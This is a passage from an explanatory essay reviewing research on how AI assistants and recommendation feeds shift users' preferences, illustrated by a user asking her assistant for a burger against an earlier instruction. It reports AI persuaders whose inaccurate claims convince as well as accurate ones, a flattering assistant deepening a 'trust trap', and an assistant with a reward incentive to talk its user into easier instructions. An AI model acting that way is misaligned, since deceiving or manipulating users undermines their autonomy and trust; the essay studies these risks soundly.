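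The other three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policies. Immediately after the conversation, AI systems had moved people's agreement by an average of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had an unrelated chat. Human persuaders, who included champion debaters, moved it by 7.3 points. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. The AI systems' effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return for it as those who had talked to a human.

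A single conversation can have a small effect on people's opinions that lasts for months. Most likely, people remembered some of what they had learnt, or kept the opinion after forgetting the reasons. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of a debater's messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims also changed attitudes more. The groups could differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that much of the persuasion worked by changing what people believed.

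If so, most of the changes were to derived preferences. Someone who learns that a small donation pays for a vaccine may give more because she already wanted to help children. Even then, she wouldn't necessarily welcome the change. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. An attitude that rests on a false claim might not survive Brandt's test of full information, even though the person's fundamental preferences haven't changed.

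### Weeks with a recommendation feed

All of these experiments tested brief use, whereas people may use the same assistant every day for years. Social media experiments give better evidence about longer use, because researchers can change people's feeds for weeks, though many of these studies still measure attitudes rather than wants. In a study published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days before the 2024 American election. Seeing fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The study is evidence of a small change in feeling towards a group, but it doesn't show how long the change would last after the feeds returned to normal.

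In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate posts from the platform's engagement-based feed and from a chronological one. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. A feed can therefore get clicks without giving people what they say they want, so researchers can't treat a rise in clicks as a change in preferences. The study didn't test whether the feed had changed what users wanted.

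In a longer experiment, reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, including their opinions about which policy issues should have priority, but had no significant effect on which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

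Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts users followed. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds still contained those activists' posts. A system can have a lasting influence even if each post affects its readers only briefly, because users' earlier choices keep bringing them similar material. The asymmetry therefore does not by itself show that the algorithm permanently changed what people value. To find out whether their preferences had also changed, researchers would have to measure what these users wanted after a period without those accounts.

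## Designs for AI assistants whose users change

Suppose Alice told her assistant in June to refuse if she asked for fast food, and in September she asks it to order a burger. A designer who wants the assistant to do "what Alice wants" can read that phrase in two ways. On a static reading, it means what she wanted when the assistant recorded her preferences, so the assistant refuses. On a dynamic reading, it means whatever she wants now, so the assistant places the order.

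The static reading risks lock-in. The dynamic reading makes the June instruction pointless, since Alice gave it to cover evenings when she would want a burger. It may also give no clear answer, because in September she may want both the burger and good health. A designer who wants something in between needs an assistant that can tell whether she has really changed, adapt if she has, and avoid changing her in ways it shouldn't.

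### Telling change from noise

Alice's order might show that she has changed her mind, or only that she is tired tonight. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured how much people's answers to the same moral questions varied over about two weeks. Participants read eight facts about each of two hypothetical patients, such as how many children they had, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink, then decided which patient should get the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

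For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their most common answer. Someone who saw a pair ten times and chose the same patient eight times would have a rate of 20 per cent. The average rate was between 6 and 20 per cent, and it was higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs. People also switched more if they took more facts into account or spent longer deciding, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

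The researchers then used each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact. The further apart two sessions were, the less the estimates agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so some of the disagreement must be due to chance, but chance alone wouldn't make it grow with the time between sessions.

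People who gave consistent answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Practice may have taught them what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut, and their answers can't show which.

The largest group, 153 people, had both unstable answers and unstable weights. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable in both ways. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since no program can reliably predict someone who switches at random. But in three of four tests, the errors for the unstable group also grew with the time since training, so a record of someone's preferences can go out of date within days. The study doesn't show how common such people are, because the researchers split the participants at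 the median, which makes about half of them unstable by definition. The participants were also laypeople making imaginary decisions.

Designers can account for changing preferences by giving recent choices more weight, and for noise by treating unusual choices as errors, but these methods work in opposite directions. Suppose Alice orders nine salads and then a burger. If all ten orders count equally, the burger gets 10 per cent of the weight. If each order counts half as much as the one after it, the burger gets about 50 per cent.

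In 2019 Lawrence Chan and three co-authors modelled an assistant for someone who has fixed preferences but is still learning what they are. That assistant could infer from the burger that Alice has discovered salads bore her, but she already knew in June how much she liked burgers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that such models leave out people whose preferences change without their becoming better informed.

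Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers should collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The assistant could therefore ask Alice what has changed since June. If her doctor has told her that an occasional burger will do no harm, she has new information. If she has had an awful day, this is the sort of evening she had in mind when she gave the instruction. But Alice may not know why she wants the burger, or may say whatever will get her one.

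### Keeping up with a user who has changed

If Alice really has changed, the assistant has to update its record of what she values, and a slow update may hold her back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind study this by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. They assume that at any time some set of values works best in the society, and that this set keeps changing. People move towards it as they learn from experience. They also move towards their neighbours' values and towards their assistant's model of them, which reflects what they valued in the past.

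Leaving out the neighbours and some random variation, the rules for one person are:

her next values = V + w × (E − V) + α × (M − V)

assistant's next model = M + λ × (V − M)

V stands for her present values, E for the values that work best, and M for the assistant's model of her. The number w is how fast she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its model, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If E moves at a steady speed, she ends up a fixed number of steps behind it:

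lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

With the researchers' default value of 0.05 for w, this gives:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 30 |

Faster updating offsets some of the delay, but it can't reduce the lag to 20 while the assistant has any influence on her, because its model always lags behind her.

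The simulated people use their assistants less when the assistant's model differs from their own values. They don't react when the model and their values are both out of date, so a person can go on trusting her assistant even though neither suits the world any longer. The researchers call this a trust trap, and point out that a flattering assistant would make it worse by hiding the difference between its model and her values. When the researchers suddenly changed which values were best, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) soon recovered, while people with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

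Anchoring could also slow change in the society itself, if its institutions follow what people value. Suppose institutions adjust to people as fast as people learn from experience. Without assistants, the society would then change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants, that fraction would fall to a third if α equals λ, and to a sixth if α is four times λ.

Faster updating has a drawback for Alice. If her new values stay the same, the values she had in June still make up 35 per cent of the assistant's model after ten updates when λ is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent when λ is 0.4. A fast assistant's model would therefore soon barely reflect her reasons for giving the instruction, even if the ten updates came from ten bad evenings. The researchers also warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth.

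The main weakness of the simulation is how it measures success. A person's utility depends on how well her values, and those her assistant acts on, fit the environment. The assistant can only pull her towards older values, so the harm it does is unsurprising. If burgers get cheaper and all Alice's friends eat them, the values that fit best might include liking burgers, and her June instruction would count as a failure to adapt. The researchers acknowledge that harmful change counts as progress in their model, and that old values might protect people if a society were abandoning human rights. They also suggest that an assistant should loosen its pull when its user falls behind, but to do that it would have to know which values she ought to be moving towards.

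### Limiting how far the assistant changes her

Alice may want the burger partly because the assistant has influenced her. In 2022 Micah Carroll and three co-authors proposed estimating how far a recommender system shifts its users' preferences and penalising it for those shifts. A system can still benefit from changing a user's preferences if the gain exceeds the penalty. In 2024 Carroll and other colleagues considered a constrained objective that forbids such influence altogether.

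Kanwal and Tran propose something in between, a budget for influence. At each time t, one compares the preferences a user would be expected to have with the assistant to those she would have under some baseline. If Δₜ is the distance between them, the assistant must satisfy two conditions:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Suppose Alice's liking for fast food would stay at 3 out of 10 without the assistant, but rises to 4, 5 and 5 in three successive months with it. The monthly distances between the two are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5. A total budget of 6 allows this if the limit on each month's distance is 2, but not if it is 1.

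Kanwal and Tran want the limit per step to control how fast preferences change, but their formula measures distance from the baseline rather than from the previous step. It would therefore allow a two-point jump in one evening as readily as a gradual rise. The formula also compares expected preferences, so if the assistant were equally likely to move Alice to 1 or to 5, the average would equal her baseline of 3 and the distance would be zero. A designer could fix both problems by changing the formula.

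A more serious weakness is that a budget doesn't account for direction, so moving Alice from 3 to 1 uses as much of it as moving her from 3 to 5. The result also depends on the baseline, which might be life without an assistant or life with a good dietitian. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing with no intervention is the wrong test for someone already heading for harm, such as from an addiction. The budget also doesn't settle what to do in September. It limits how hard the assistant may argue for or against the burger, but both ordering it and refusing could affect what Alice wants later.

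Designers could try to remove the assistant's reason to influence its user, instead of limiting the influence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant may do better by getting its user to give it easier instructions. Suppose it scores 10 for refusing a burger, which it never gets wrong, and 7 for ordering one, because restaurants make mistakes. If it adds up its scores over many evenings, it has a reason to talk Alice into keeping her June instruction.

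They suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would prefer one future to another only if Alice gave the same instructions at the same times in both, so it would have no preference about whether she keeps or drops the June instruction. It would still try to carry out whichever instruction was in force. They say it is unclear how to build such a system at scale. The assistant could also still influence Alice by accident, because what it says can affect her even if it has no motive to steer her.

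### Deciding which influence is legitimate

Alice might welcome some influence, so designers also need to know which kinds are acceptable. In her 2023 work on the value change problem, Nora Ammann treats a change as illegitimate if it damages a person's ability to intervene in how her own values develop. Suppose the assistant slips pictures of burgers into Alice's recipes when she is usually hungry. She can't resist an influence she doesn't know about, so the change would be illegitimate. If the assistant instead tells her that one burger a week would do her little harm, and shows her the evidence, she can check it and disagree.

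This test explains why persuasion can be acceptable even when it works. But the ability to intervene comes in degrees. Alice might notice the pictures and be too tired to object, and it is unclear how tired she would have to be before the influence became illegitimate. The test also leaves open what the assistant should do if nobody influenced her, because it concerns how she came to want the burger.

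Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think that people's own preferences should help decide which preference changes are acceptable. These include meta-preferences, which philosophers call higher-order preferences, such as Alice's wish that she liked salad more. They also include preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences are changed. Alice might want to like salad but not want the assistant to bring this about with hidden messages.

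They also describe how an interface can change preferences through behaviour. If burgers are one tap away, Alice will probably order more of them, which may make her like them more. An obstacle, such as a ten-minute wait, could have the opposite effect. Behavioural scientists call obstacles "sludge" when they serve the company's interests at the user's expense, so a wait that Alice had asked for wouldn't count.

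Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so the June instruction shouldn't win merely because it expresses a preference about which wants to act on. If Alice was only mildly worried in June and has longed for a burger ever since, the assistant may have good reason to order one. They also doubt that calm reflection always reveals what someone truly wants, since some people feel that their more emotional moments do. The main weakness of their proposal is that it gives no way to measure or weigh these preferences, though the paper is mainly a call for research and they don't claim to have solved this.

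Kanwal and Tran turn some of these ideas into conditions for a system to meet. It should try to improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five conditions. One is the budget for influence. The other four would apply to Alice as follows:

| Condition | What it requires | What it means for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | A craving that clashes with her concern for her health counts against the assistant |
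| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she isn't too dissatisfied with what happened | The assistant should avoid an order she will regret |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences are not expected to grow | It can't soothe her with false claims about burgers |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It might order tonight's burger without deleting the June instruction |

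The assistant could meet some of these conditions in the wrong way. It could end the conflict between Alice's craving and her concern for her health by making her care less about her health. She would then approve of the change in retrospect. If the assistant told her nothing false and kept her options open, only the budget for influence would prevent this.

Kanwal and Tran don't say how large that budget should be, and they describe the other limits, the baseline and the ways of measuring preferences as open research questions. Almost any policy would pass if the limits were generous, and perhaps none would if they were strict. A designer can therefore use their proposal to decide what to measure, but not yet to decide whether the assistant should order the burger.

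### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should build AI assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, rather than treat a user's preferences as the target. Someone's preferences can change by choice, by drift or through a transformative experience, and being well informed doesn't show which set to follow. They think current training is already closer to this approach than its usual description suggests, because the people who compare chatbot answers often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would enjoy.

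They suggest some of these standards. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what its user, Alice, wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, and helps her make them without pretending to know the best answer. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. It still has to learn whether she likes burgers, but it shouldn't decide what to do from that alone.

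In September, a good human assistant would probably remind Alice of what she said in June and ask whether she still meant it, rather than order the burger without comment or flatly refuse. A very good one would have asked in June what to do if she changed her mind. Alice might have said that she could cancel the instruction, but only with a day's notice. She could then still change her mind, but not on impulse when she was hungry on a Friday night. This mild form of precommitment doesn't require the assistant to work out whether her June or September preference is the real one.

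But if nobody asked her in June, people will disagree about what a good assistant would do. Some will say it should act like a friend who has promised to hide someone's cigarettes and keeps them hidden. Others will say that an adult is entitled to a burger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate and agree on such standards, so the disagreement becomes one about everybody's norms rather than Alice's preferences. Those norms change too. When the DeepMind researchers added developers' values to their simulation, these drew different communities towards the same outlook, even when people had little influence on one another.

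Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want different AI systems to follow different norms, which should reduce this pressure. Whether Alice gets her burger would then depend partly on which assistant she chose, and she may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to food.
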